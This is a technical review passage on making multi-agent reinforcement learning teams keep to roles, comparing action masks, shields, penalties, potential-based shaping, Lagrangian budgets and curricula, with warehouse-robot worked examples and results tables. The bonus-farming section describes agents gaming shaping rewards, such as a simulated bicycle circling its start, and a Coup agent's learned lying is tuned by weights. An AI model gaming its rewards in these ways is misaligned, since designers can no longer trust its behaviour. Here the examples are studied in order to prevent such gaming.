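One objection to hard roles is that someone has to write a rule for every situation, because a role permits no action in a situation its rules don't cover. The software may not report such a gap. When a mask sets every logit to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero. When it sets them all to −10⁸, the logits are equal, so every forbidden action becomes equally likely.

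Designers can reduce this risk by including an action that every role permits, such as waiting. Ali and colleagues use a "null action" that assigns no task. But waiting may break a rule. In the warehouse environment that Adalat and colleagues use, an unloaded robot must not stay in the way of one that is carrying a requested shelf. In some positions, no move by the unloaded robot is safe against every move the loaded robot might make, so an independent mask can become empty. A contract avoids this by also limiting the loaded robot's moves.

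Narrow views make the problem worse. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build shields for agents that cannot communicate. Each shield keeps track of the situations that are consistent with its agent's observations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. They tested two shields with three agents that moved at random on a small grid with many obstacles:

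| How far each agent sees | Shield | Runs in which a shield had no safe action to offer | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | Permissive | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| One cell | Cautious | 0% | 0.6% |
| Two cells | Permissive | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| Two cells | Cautious | 0% | 0.9% |

No agents collided in any of these runs. The cautious shield always had an answer, but the answer was often to stay put.

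Another option is to relax the rule when no action satisfies it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that estimates the probability that each action will eventually lead to an unsafe state. The tool permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold, such as 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one. The agent can then always act, but the threshold no longer holds in every state.

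A shield also depends on its model of the environment, and the proofs by Alshiekh and colleagues no longer apply if the environment does something the model excludes. They call the need for a model the main downside of their method but consider it unavoidable, because identifying unsafe actions requires some knowledge of their consequences. Roles are easier to specify in this respect, since the designer decides what each one includes.

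Soft constraints still require written rules, since the penalties in MOISE+MARL rely on the same sets of permitted actions as hard constraints. However, a penalty can also respond to an unpredicted outcome, such as a collision, whereas a mask must be ready before the agent acts. According to *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), practitioners currently use penalties when they cannot compute a mask in advance.

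### Learning when a rule applies

Sometimes the designer can state the rule but the agent cannot easily tell when it applies. A robot that must follow the rule "Do not seal an unscanned box", for example, may receive only pixels from its camera and have to infer from them whether a box has been scanned. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to make this kind of inference. One of their tests is a form of Sudoku in which the agent sees images of handwritten digits.

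The designer writes a precondition for each action, which allows a number in a cell only if it does not already appear in that row or column. The designer also states which boards are possible, for example by ruling out boards where a cell holds two numbers. The network uses the image to find the most likely board that obeys these rules. The software then masks every action whose precondition fails on that board.

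The network learns from whether each move led to a violation, so nobody has to label the digits. The agent must therefore commit some violations before the mask becomes accurate. On a 5×5 board, 2.5% of training episodes contained a violation, compared with 100% for a standard algorithm without a mask. A learned mask is still unsuitable for actions that an agent must never try. The rules must also be correct, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work.

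Zabounidis and colleagues train the agent with exact masks while also training the network to predict which actions are valid. When the predictions replaced the exact masks after training, the average score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2.

### Keeping up with the agent

A mask or shield must also be available at every step. For a simple role, the software only has to look up a list or run a short program. Shields need more computation, but much of it can happen before training. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk of every action in every state of the model once and store the results. Han and colleagues convert their rules into a circuit whose size can grow exponentially with the number of rules. They build it only once, and each query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

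The measured delays from shielding are often small. In the experiments in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), shielding never lengthened training by more than 15%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports that a shield that computes while the agent runs took less than 4 milliseconds per query on average, even in the slowest setting. By comparison, a warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each.

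Enforcing a role can take much more computation when actions are continuous, such as how hard to turn a motor. There is no list to filter, so the software may have to solve an optimisation problem to find a safe action. In a pendulum task in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method made training at least four times slower, and another took almost twice as long as the first. Roles that select from a short list of actions avoid this extra computation.

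## The case for rewarding adherence

Masks and shields work well only if the designer has chosen good roles, and the designer has to guess before training how the team should divide its work. In the warehouse, the designer's roles earn the team 8 per round. The robots could earn 10 by swapping jobs, but hard roles prevent them from trying, so training produces no evidence that the designer guessed wrong. If the designer instead penalises robots for leaving their roles, they can still try swapping, and can learn to keep doing it if the gain exceeds the penalty. The designer can then see which rules the team keeps breaking despite the penalty, and revise the roles.

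Learning agents find strategies that nobody planned. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) note in *SAT-MARL* that these sometimes perform better than expected but can also be dangerous. They add that removing actions doesn't teach agents to coordinate. Suppose several robots need to leave through the same exit. An action mask that blocks every colliding move prevents accidents, but it gives no robot a reason to let another go first, so they may all stand still. This is an argument against relying on masks alone, since a designer can also penalise delay.

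### Charging for violations

Ritz and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated factory, where up to eight agents carried items around a 5×5 grid of machines. The agents earned 1 for each processing task they finished and lost 0.1 per step. Under the full set of penalties, they also lost 0.2 for using a machine (to discourage them from queuing at the wrong one), 0.1 for straying from the paths, 0.4 for colliding and 1 for ignoring an emergency stop.

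These penalties reduced violations in teams of four and eight agents, and slowed only the larger team. Ritz and colleagues then started training with only the task reward, the step cost and the path penalty, and added the other penalties later in training. By the end, violations were nearly as rare as when all the penalties applied from the start, and the agents finished sooner. They suggest that some penalties interfere with exploration if agents face them too early.

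The emergency stop was a harder test because agents could finish faster by ignoring it. Six agents that faced every penalty from the start learned to obey the stop, but they didn't finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. When the penalty was introduced halfway through training, they learned to obey the stop and finish in time.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the warehouse designer subtracts a penalty c from the team's reward for each robot that leaves its role. If both leave, the team receives 10 − 2c. Keeping to the roles yields 8, so it is better only if c exceeds 1. A smaller penalty deters only departures that gain little. At c = 0.5, the team still does better if both robots leave, because it receives 9 instead of 8. If leaving were worth only 8.5 before the penalty, the team would receive 7.5 and would do better if the robots stayed.

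A charge just above 1 makes conformity the best outcome, but it may not change the behaviour of robots that have already learned to leave their roles. If only one of them returns to its role, no order goes out and the team earns −c. When c is below 10, that is worse than the 10 − 2c the team earns when both leave. For any charge between 1 and 10, both robots leaving is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Getting the robots to return one at a time takes a charge above 10, about ten times the charge that makes conformity optimal.

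Penalties also have to outweigh gains that last. Suppose the fetcher's role forbids it to move the packing bench, but moving it once would save time worth 0.1 on that step and every later one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total gain is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

A one-off penalty must exceed 10 to deter the robot, even though the gain on any single step looks negligible. With a discount factor of 0.999, the penalty must exceed 100.

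The form of the penalty matters too. If the robots leave their roles together on a share x of rounds, their average reward rises by 2x. A penalty of κx removes the incentive once κ exceeds 2. A penalty of ρx² is almost zero when x is small, so a few violations always increase the net reward. The share that maximises net reward is 1/ρ, so even ρ = 100 leaves violations on 1% of rounds. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically match a strict limit exactly only if the coefficient grows without bound. Large coefficients also make the learning signal noisier and can make policies too cautious. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a penalty proportional to the amount by which a limit is exceeded needs only a finite coefficient in each policy update. The coefficient must be at least as large as the limit's Lagrange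 multiplier, which measures how much reward a slightly looser limit would bring.

### Bonuses that agents can farm

A designer can also reward agents for good behaviour, as MOISE+MARL does with missions, but agents may collect the bonus without doing the task. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must travel along a line to a goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching it and a penalty of 1 for each step. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forwards now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forwards and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it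 for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Mission bonuses can have the same flaw. If the fetcher earns a bonus of 2 whenever it brings an item to the bench, it can repeatedly drive off with the item and bring it back while nothing gets packed. The problem is worse if the mission is an obligation, because obligations carry a larger bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give guidance that agents cannot farm. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, its reward changes by

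F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the potential is 2 when the item is at the bench and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Bringing the item to the bench earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Taking it away on the next step costs 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the round trip earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the potential of the starting situation, Φ(s₀). The agent's total discounted reward is therefore its original total minus Φ(s₀), whatever it does. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this still holds if the potential changes during training, as long as the formula uses the potential each situation had when the agent was in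 it.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial Q-values, so the designer's advice acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

### Guidance cannot make conformity optimal

This protection against farming also limits what potential-based shaping can do for roles. If the best policy departs from the roles, it is still the best policy after shaping. Lowering the potential by c with every violation doesn't get around this, because the proof for episodes that end requires the final state to have a potential of 0. Without discounting, after three violations the potential is −3c, and the last step raises it back to 0, which cancels all three penalties.

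The designer therefore has to choose between guiding the search and changing its objective. Ng and colleagues prove that any added reward that isn't potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environments. They treat this as a source of bugs, but a designer who wants robots to keep to roles that earn 8 when they could earn 10 has to change the optimal policy on purpose.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria in a team. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) add in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that no other form of shaping can guarantee this in every game. But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn.

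Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a second stage, where both agents pick one of two actions. They earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The experiment compared four kinds of reward, with 100 runs for each:

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | To match, in 100% of cases |
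| Potential that favours mismatching | To take the safe 9 |
| Fixed bonuses, with the largest (30) for mismatching | To mismatch |

The misleading potential kept the agents from reaching the best outcome, but they couldn't learn to mismatch from it, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. With the fixed bonus they could learn to mismatch, since 30 − 10 is more than 10.

The warehouse has two equilibria, one where both robots keep to their roles and one where both abandon them. A potential that favours each robot's usual workplace might lead the team to keep to its roles, even though abandoning them yields more reward. Such shaping can promote conformity only if conformity was already an equilibrium, and it doesn't guarantee that the team will learn to conform.

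### A budget instead of a price

Designers often know how many violations they can accept but not what penalty would produce that number. Suppose it is acceptable for both robots in the warehouse to leave their roles on 10% of rounds. The team does best to leave on every round if the penalty per robot is below 1 and never to leave if it is above 1, so no fixed penalty makes 10% the unique best choice.

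Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that a similar failure occurs in a simple problem outside reinforcement learning. Every penalty coefficient below 1 produces a solution that breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 produces one that stays far below it and performs substantially worse. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, designers who wanted a neural network to use at most half of its parameters had to train it seven times to find an acceptable penalty. Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning but relaxes a requirement. A stated limit, by contrast, is a number that other people can check. They accept, however, that penalties may suit a requirement that is only a preference, as a role often is.

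Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the limit. Each violation has a cost, and the team maximises its expected reward, J_R, while keeping its expected total cost, J_C, within a budget d. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ (J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. While the agents learn to increase L, the algorithm adjusts the price after each batch of experience:

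λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget is 10 violations per episode, the agents commit 30, λ is 1 and η is 0.01. λ then rises by 0.01 × 20, to 1.2. If violations drop to 5 in the next episode, λ falls to 1.15. If they stay below the budget, λ eventually reaches 0 and violations carry no penalty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) applies this by giving the agent r − λc at each step, where r is the ordinary reward and c is now the cost of the action. This is the same kind of penalty as before, except that λ changes in response to behaviour.

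The penalty can overshoot. In the warehouse, the team's best response switches from always leaving to never leaving at a penalty of 1, so a penalty that moves around this value could make the robots alternate between the two. Ramirez and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method solved their example at every limit they tried, provided the penalty updates included enough damping.

### Budgets for several agents

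Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to cooperative teams in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. In their model, the agents share a reward, but each has its own budgets and its own costs, which depend on its own actions. This fits roles well because a designer can give each robot a cost of 1 for every out-of-role action and allow the packer fewer violations than the fetcher.

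Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) and MAPPO-Lagrangian are two algorithms for raising a team's reward while limiting costs. In MACPO, the agents update their policies one after another. Each looks for a small change that raises the team's reward and keeps its own estimated costs within budget, given the changes earlier agents have just made. In theory, the team's reward never falls from one update to the next, and every new joint policy respects the budgets. The practical version relies on estimates from samples, so it loses these guarantees. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses adjustable multipliers to weigh costs against reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as easier to implement and faster on most difficult tasks, but without a guarantee that the agents will respect hard limits.

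Recent work distributes the setting of penalty multipliers across the team. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has its own multiplier, which rises after any episode in which that agent misses its target. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents communicate to agree on a multiplier for a shared limit. The remaining violation shrinks as the agents communicate for more rounds, adjust the multiplier in smaller steps, have a better-connected network or use more flexible policies.

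### Who broke the rule?

A penalty on the shared reward also punishes agents that followed the rules, which can distort what they learn. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates this with three robots carrying a large load past an obstacle. To avoid a collision, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive equal blame for a collision, they all change course and the load gets stuck.

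Their method weights each robot's cost by its influence. It uses a mathematical model of the robots' motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the smallest distance between load and obstacle during the episode. Suppose a collision adds a cost of 0.6 and the three robots' influences are 4, 1 and 1. With equal weights, each robot would receive a cost of 0.6. The method instead assigns them 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which keeps the average at 0.6.

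After training, Zheng and colleagues tested the robots with one obstacle. They compared SafeDiSTL with both of Gu and colleagues' algorithms and with MAPPO, a standard method that ignores the constraint:

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

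MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced collisions but completed no more safe deliveries than the method that ignored collisions. SafeDiSTL's advantage may not come entirely from its division of blame, because it also measures cost differently from the other methods. The advantage shrank as the task became harder. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 3.5% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2.2%.

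Role violations are much easier to attribute to an agent than collisions are, because the software checks each action against the role of the agent that took it. MOISE+MARL loses this information only when it adds the penalty to the shared reward. The designer could instead penalise only the agent responsible, but that changes the size of the penalty needed. If both warehouse robots leave their roles, each then receives 10 − c instead of 10 − 2c, so c must exceed 2 rather than 1 to make conformity better.

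The factory experiments by Ritz and colleagues offer some evidence that penalising agents individually helps. With eight agents and the full set of penalties, agents rewarded individually committed fewer violations than agents trained on a shared reward with either of two other algorithms. But the learning algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual rewards.

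### Changing the price after training

A fixed penalty becomes part of what an agent learns, so a designer who later wants stricter roles would normally have to retrain the agent. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) avoids this by keeping the parts of the reward separate. The agent learns one Q-value for each part. Weights determine how much each part counts when the agent chooses an action, but despite the method's name, they don't make any action unavailable.

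For a role, one part could be the task reward and another the number of violations. Suppose the agent expects a task reward of 10 and one violation if it leaves its role, and a task reward of 8 and no violations if it stays. With a weight of −1 on violations, leaving is worth 9 and staying is worth 8, so the agent leaves. If the designer changes the weight to −3, leaving is worth 7, so the agent stays, without further training.

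Keane and colleagues tested the method on lying in Coup, a card game in which players may bluff about their cards. They trained an agent only to win, but it also learned separate values for lying successfully, challenging opponents' lies and baiting opponents into mistaken challenges. They varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. Negative weights almost eliminated lying and barely affected the agent's win rate. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often.

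Coup is a competitive game, and a cooperative team may be harder to adjust in this way. Each robot's Q-values reflect how its teammates behaved during training. If a new weight makes the fetcher return to its role but the packer does not return to its own, the fetcher's estimates are out of date and the team earns nothing. The method also works only with algorithms that learn action values, and Keane and colleagues leave extending it to policy gradient methods for future work.

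## The case for combining the two

A designer can use hard constraints for some rules and soft constraints for others. In the warehouse, a robot that drives into its teammate may break it, while a robot that packs when it should be fetching delays an order at worst. The designer can ban the first action and penalise the second. The designer can also change how strict a rule is between early training, late training and deployment.

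### Where penalties and bans meet

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ban is the limiting case of a penalty by writing an action mask into the reward. At each step, a permitted action earns its usual reward, while any other action earns a reward of −P and ends the episode. If P is finite, the mask is a soft constraint. As P grows without bound, the best policy gives forbidden actions zero probability, as it would under a hard mask.

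Verbalised action masking (VAM) puts the mask in a language model's prompt, as a list of permitted chess moves. The software penalises any answer that isn't on the list, but the penalty is finite, so the model can still name a move that isn't permitted. The aim is better exploration rather than safety. A model tends to propose the same few moves, so the software removes them from the list and prompts it again, until the model finds the move a chess engine rates best or runs out of attempts. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more unfamiliar puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the shrinking list.

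An infinite penalty is often unnecessary. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end when a single agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They prove that the optimal policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending if the penalty exceeds

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

and is also worse than any ordinary reward. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected time to finish. C, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 20 and C is 1, a penalty just above 20 is enough. If C is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 200.

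Both results apply only once the agent has learned the best policy. An agent must take a forbidden action to experience the penalty, however large it is. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* estimates the penalty as the agent learns, and raises it when the agent keeps entering unsafe states. Larger penalties also slowed learning in the grid world where Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared them. A penalty can therefore replace a ban only if the designer can accept violations while the agent learns.

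### Dividing the rules

This suggests sorting the rules by the cost of a single violation. Training then works as follows:

1. The designer puts every rule that agents must never break into a hard set, and attaches a penalty or bonus to each of the others.
2. At each step, a mask or shield removes the actions that the hard set forbids.
3. The agent chooses from all the remaining actions, including those outside its role.
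4. The software adds mission bonuses to the task reward and subtracts any penalties.

If the warehouse designer bans collisions and deducts 0.5 from the reward for each robot that leaves its role, the robots can still discover that swapping jobs earns more reward than conforming. If the designer sets the penalty at 5 by mistake, the team may settle for a reward of 8, but the robots still won't collide. The penalties can also stay small, since they no longer have to deter collisions.

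The Kubernetes system of Soulé and colleagues makes a similar division, with hard roles and soft missions. Mixing hard and soft rules within a single role is awkward in MOISE+MARL, because constraint hardness applies to the whole role at each step and a fully hard role carries no penalty. To combine a ban with a preference, the designer could write a hard role that permits everything except the dangerous actions and express the preference as a mission bonus.

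### Starting strict and relaxing

Some limits are useful only while an agent is learning. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) trained armies of 50 to 95 units in the video game StarCraft. Each unit has 17 actions, so 80 units have about 10⁹⁸ joint actions. At first, every unit had to take the same action, which left only 17 joint actions. The researchers then split the army into two groups and later into four, but units in the same group still had to act alike. Four groups have 17⁴ = 83,521 joint actions.

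The agent learns a separate value function for each level of restriction. Experience from a strict level also trains the looser ones, because every action at the strict level is still available there. The estimates build on one another:

Q_{ℓ+1}(s, a) = Q_ℓ(s, parent(a)) + Δ(s, a)

Here ℓ is the level, parent(a) is the coarser action that a refines, and Δ is a learned correction that starts near zero. For example, the estimate for "the left group attacks north" starts from the estimate for "everyone attacks north". The agent switches between levels gradually. When the schedule is at 1.3, it plays 70% of episodes at level 1 and 30% at level 2.

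An army trained as a single group learned quickly but stopped improving early because it couldn't surround the enemy. An army split into four groups from the start struggled to explore. Starting with one group and adding more during training consistently beat both. Going beyond four groups slightly reduced final performance, even though allowing more groups loosens the constraint and so can't make the best possible policy worse.

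Farquhar and colleagues restricted how units acted together rather than assigning roles. With roles, lifting the constraint may come too late to help. Under hard roles, the warehouse robots would learn to earn 8, but after the designer lifts them, the team earns nothing if only one robot leaves its role. Robots that explore independently rarely leave together, so the team may stay at 8. Lifting a ban also means that nothing prevents the actions it covered.

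### Starting free and tightening

The opposite schedule suits agents that would rarely earn a reward under the final limits. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) considers tasks in which an episode earns its reward only if its total cost stays within a budget. An untrained agent may never stay within the budget, in which case it gets no reward to learn from.

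The method starts with a loose budget and tightens it as the agent improves. Before each update, it runs some trial episodes and finds the smallest budget, no lower than the final one, at which the average reward reaches a chosen threshold. The agent then trains with that budget. If the agent cannot reach the threshold even with no limit, the method lowers the threshold to the reward the agent can earn.

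Suppose an order is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the final budget is two role violations per episode. The robots complete an order in eight of ten trial episodes, with 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20 violations. None of these episodes would earn anything under the final budget. With a budget of nine, five of them earn 1, so the average over all ten is 0.5 and training continues with that budget. The budget falls when the robots start to complete orders with fewer violations.

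Tzannetos and colleagues prove that, in a simple tree-shaped environment, their schedule speeds up learning compared with applying the final budget throughout. They also used it to shorten a language model's reasoning. At first, the model explained a 30% discount on $100 in full sentences, but after 400,000 training episodes it wrote only "100*.7=70". Long answers during training do no harm, but the method is less suitable where early violations are dangerous, because it deliberately permits them.

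Designers can tighten penalties in the same way. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes simulated drivers whose penalties for collisions and leaving the road rise linearly during training, while a bonus for making progress fades to zero. The factory agents of Ritz and colleagues also finished sooner when some of their penalties were introduced late in training.

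Such schedules may not help in every task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, tested the related idea of curricula that made tasks progressively harder. The curricula improved results with a simulated walker and a humanoid but not in a task where a simple robot had to reach a goal.

### Setting the trade-off at run time

A designer can also leave part of the decision until after training. Strategy Masking does this for one agent, but in a team, one robot may respond to a new penalty while its teammate doesn't. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents CG-CMARL, a method that makes the agents choose together.

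For every pair of agents, CG-CMARL learns two value functions. Q_prim estimates the future task reward, and Q_cost estimates future violations as a negative number. When the agents act, the software combines them:

Q = Q_prim + λ Q_cost

As before, λ is the price of a violation. The designer can change it without retraining, because neither function depends on it.

The team then uses the Max-Sum algorithm to find a good joint action. Each agent receives a message listing, for each action it could take, the best total the pair could achieve if the other agent responded well. With two warehouse robots and a λ of 2, the fetcher's message gives 8 for keeping to its role, with the packer keeping to its own, and 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 for leaving, with the packer leaving too. The packer receives the same numbers, so both return to their roles. Any λ above 1 is enough to bring them back, whereas λ had to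 be above 10 when the robots changed their behaviour one at a time.

With three or more agents, each agent belongs to several pairs, so it adds up the messages it receives and passes the totals on for several rounds. The result is approximate but takes much less computation than checking every joint action. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, while ten rounds of messages take about 280,000 operations.

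In the experiments, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without overlapping. These are some of the results for two team sizes, each averaged over two training runs:

| λ | Landmarks covered, 3 agents | Overlapping pairs per 1,000 steps, 3 agents | Landmarks covered, 10 agents | Overlapping pairs per 1,000 steps, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 5.5 | 27.1% | 122 |
| 0.2 | 46.2% | 3.7 | 27.6% | 107 |
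| 1 | 17.5% | 3.4 | 21.8% | 53 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 1.7 | 1.9% | 20 |

With three agents, a λ of 0.2 worked much better than any comparison method, none of which covered more than 24.2% of landmarks. Raising λ to 1 cut coverage by more than half and prevented few further overlaps. The paper's text gives 70–82% coverage for moderate values of λ, which the full results don't support.

The paper also claims that CG-CMARL beats every alternative at all team sizes, but its results for ten agents are less clear. MAPPO-Lagrangian covered 12.6% of landmarks with 25 overlapping pairs per 1,000 steps, while CG-CMARL at a λ of 2 covered 12.2% with 34. However, MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage varied widely between runs.

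No value of λ eliminated overlaps, so the multiplier can't replace a ban. The convergence proof also doesn't strictly apply to the agents' actual behaviour, because Q_cost is calculated as if they will pursue only the task from the next step onwards. But a designer could add a ban by setting the combined value of every forbidden action to minus infinity before Max-Sum runs. The ban would then hold at every λ, provided that a permitted joint action always existed.

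### Adding learned limits to an expert controller

Engineers often already have a controller that keeps robots safe but coordinates them badly. Amir, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoDe*, keep such a controller and train the robots to add further limits of their own. At each step, the controller looks for the movement u that best serves its built-in objective, such as heading for the goal, while obeying its safety constraints. A learned policy adds one more constraint:

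‖u − a‖ ≤ b

The policy chooses a suggested movement, a, and how far the controller may depart from it, b. The larger b is, the more the controller determines the movement.

Suppose the controller's target forward speed is 1 metre per second, but the safety constraints cap the speed at 0.6. If the policy's suggested speed is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the robot drives at 0.3, the fastest speed both limits allow. If b is 1 instead, the learned limit has no effect and the robot drives at 0.6. If the suggested speed is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the learned limit requires at least 0.8, which conflicts with the safety cap. The software then relaxes the learned limit just enough to permit 0.6, but never relaxes the safety constraints.

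Amir and colleagues prove that, by choosing a small b, the policy can make a robot follow any path that stays strictly inside the safety constraints, to any desired accuracy. A poor built-in objective therefore doesn't rule out good behaviour, although badly chosen safety constraints still can. They tested the method in four simulated tasks, with these average rewards per step:

| Task | ReCoDe | Controller alone | Learned policy with a shield | Learned policy alone |
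|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping places in a narrow corridor | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −4.50 |
| Travelling without losing contact | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.38 | −3.85 |
| Reaching goals in a crowded room | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Spreading sensors over an area | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

In the corridor, the average collision penalty during training was 0.0001 with ReCoDe and 9.4 for the policy that learned alone. Amir and colleagues then put six real robots in a corridor 90 centimetres wide. The original controller deadlocked in every trial, while the robots with ReCoDe consistently swapped places without breaking the safety margins.

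The policy is supposed to learn when to rely on the controller. In the corridor, b tended to be smaller when more robots were nearby and larger when the robot was closer to its goal, as Amir and colleagues predicted. However, the correlations were only about −0.03 and 0.08, so each factor accounted for less than 1% of the variation in b. The evidence for keeping the controller's objective is better. Policies that learned the objective, either alongside the constraint or instead of it, improved more slowly and received less reward.

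The safety guarantee requires that the original constraints always leave at least one possible movement, which Amir and colleagues assume. It also covers only the hazards those constraints describe, and the learned limits may or may not prevent others.

### Putting safety above the task

A mask doesn't help when every available action breaks some rule. A strict priority ordering still gives an answer, because it compares the actions on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) proposes such an ordering for cooperative teams, with the task reward ranked last. The paper is a doctoral research outline, and the team version doesn't have results yet.

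Rosen plans to turn the ordering into reward weights, so that standard learning algorithms can use it. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, already use weights of this kind to score single agents. The least important rule has a weight of 1. Each rule above it has the weight

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in compliance that the designer considers significant. If β is 0.01, the second rule from the bottom has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200, the third 20,200 and the fourth 2,040,200. A one-point improvement in compliance with the second rule, say from 98% to 99%, is then worth 200 × 0.01 = 2, while perfect compliance with the lowest rule is worth only 1.

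But lower rules can still outweigh a higher one when the difference in how often the higher rule is obeyed is smaller than β. Breaking the second rule in 0.4% of episodes incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the agent would accept those violations to go from never obeying the lowest rule to always obeying it. Weights guarantee a strict ordering only if the possible policies cannot differ by such small amounts. Rosen aims to find weights that are large enough for deterministic policies. The formula in *ROSARL* already gives a bound on the weight needed for one rule, avoiding unsafe endings.

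*MoralityGym* contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent may, for example, divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Rosen and colleagues compared agents on 14 combinations of scenario and ordering, scoring compliance from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Weighted penalties added to the reward | 0.786–0.996 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, with a cost budget | 0.470–0.906 |
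| PPO-Lagrangian, with an adjustable multiplier | 0.019–0.764 |
| Random actions | 0.051–0.955 |

Weighted penalties scored best in all 14 combinations, while PPO-Lagrangian scored worse than random actions in 13. The penalties used the same kind of weights as the score, so that method was trained on something close to what the score measures. The score also ignores whether the agent completed its task. Even so, fixed penalties can express priorities better than a limit on the total weight of violations, which treats one serious violation the same as many minor ones that add up to the same weight.

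### More settings and weaker guarantees

Every combination gives the designer more to tune. A schedule needs a starting point and a pace, CG-CMARL needs a λ, and a priority ordering needs a β. The designer must also decide which rules to make hard. Some combinations lose the guarantee that justified the hard constraint. For example, robots can collide if a ban on collisions weakens during training or applies only on most steps.

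Defenders of combining can reply that the safety guarantee survives as long as the hard constraints are never relaxed. Bonuses, multipliers and schedules influence which permitted actions the agent chooses, but they cannot add a forbidden one. If the designer tunes them badly, the team earns less reward but doesn't become less safe. Only rules that exist for efficiency, such as who fetches and who packs, should relax on a schedule or carry a penalty for violation.

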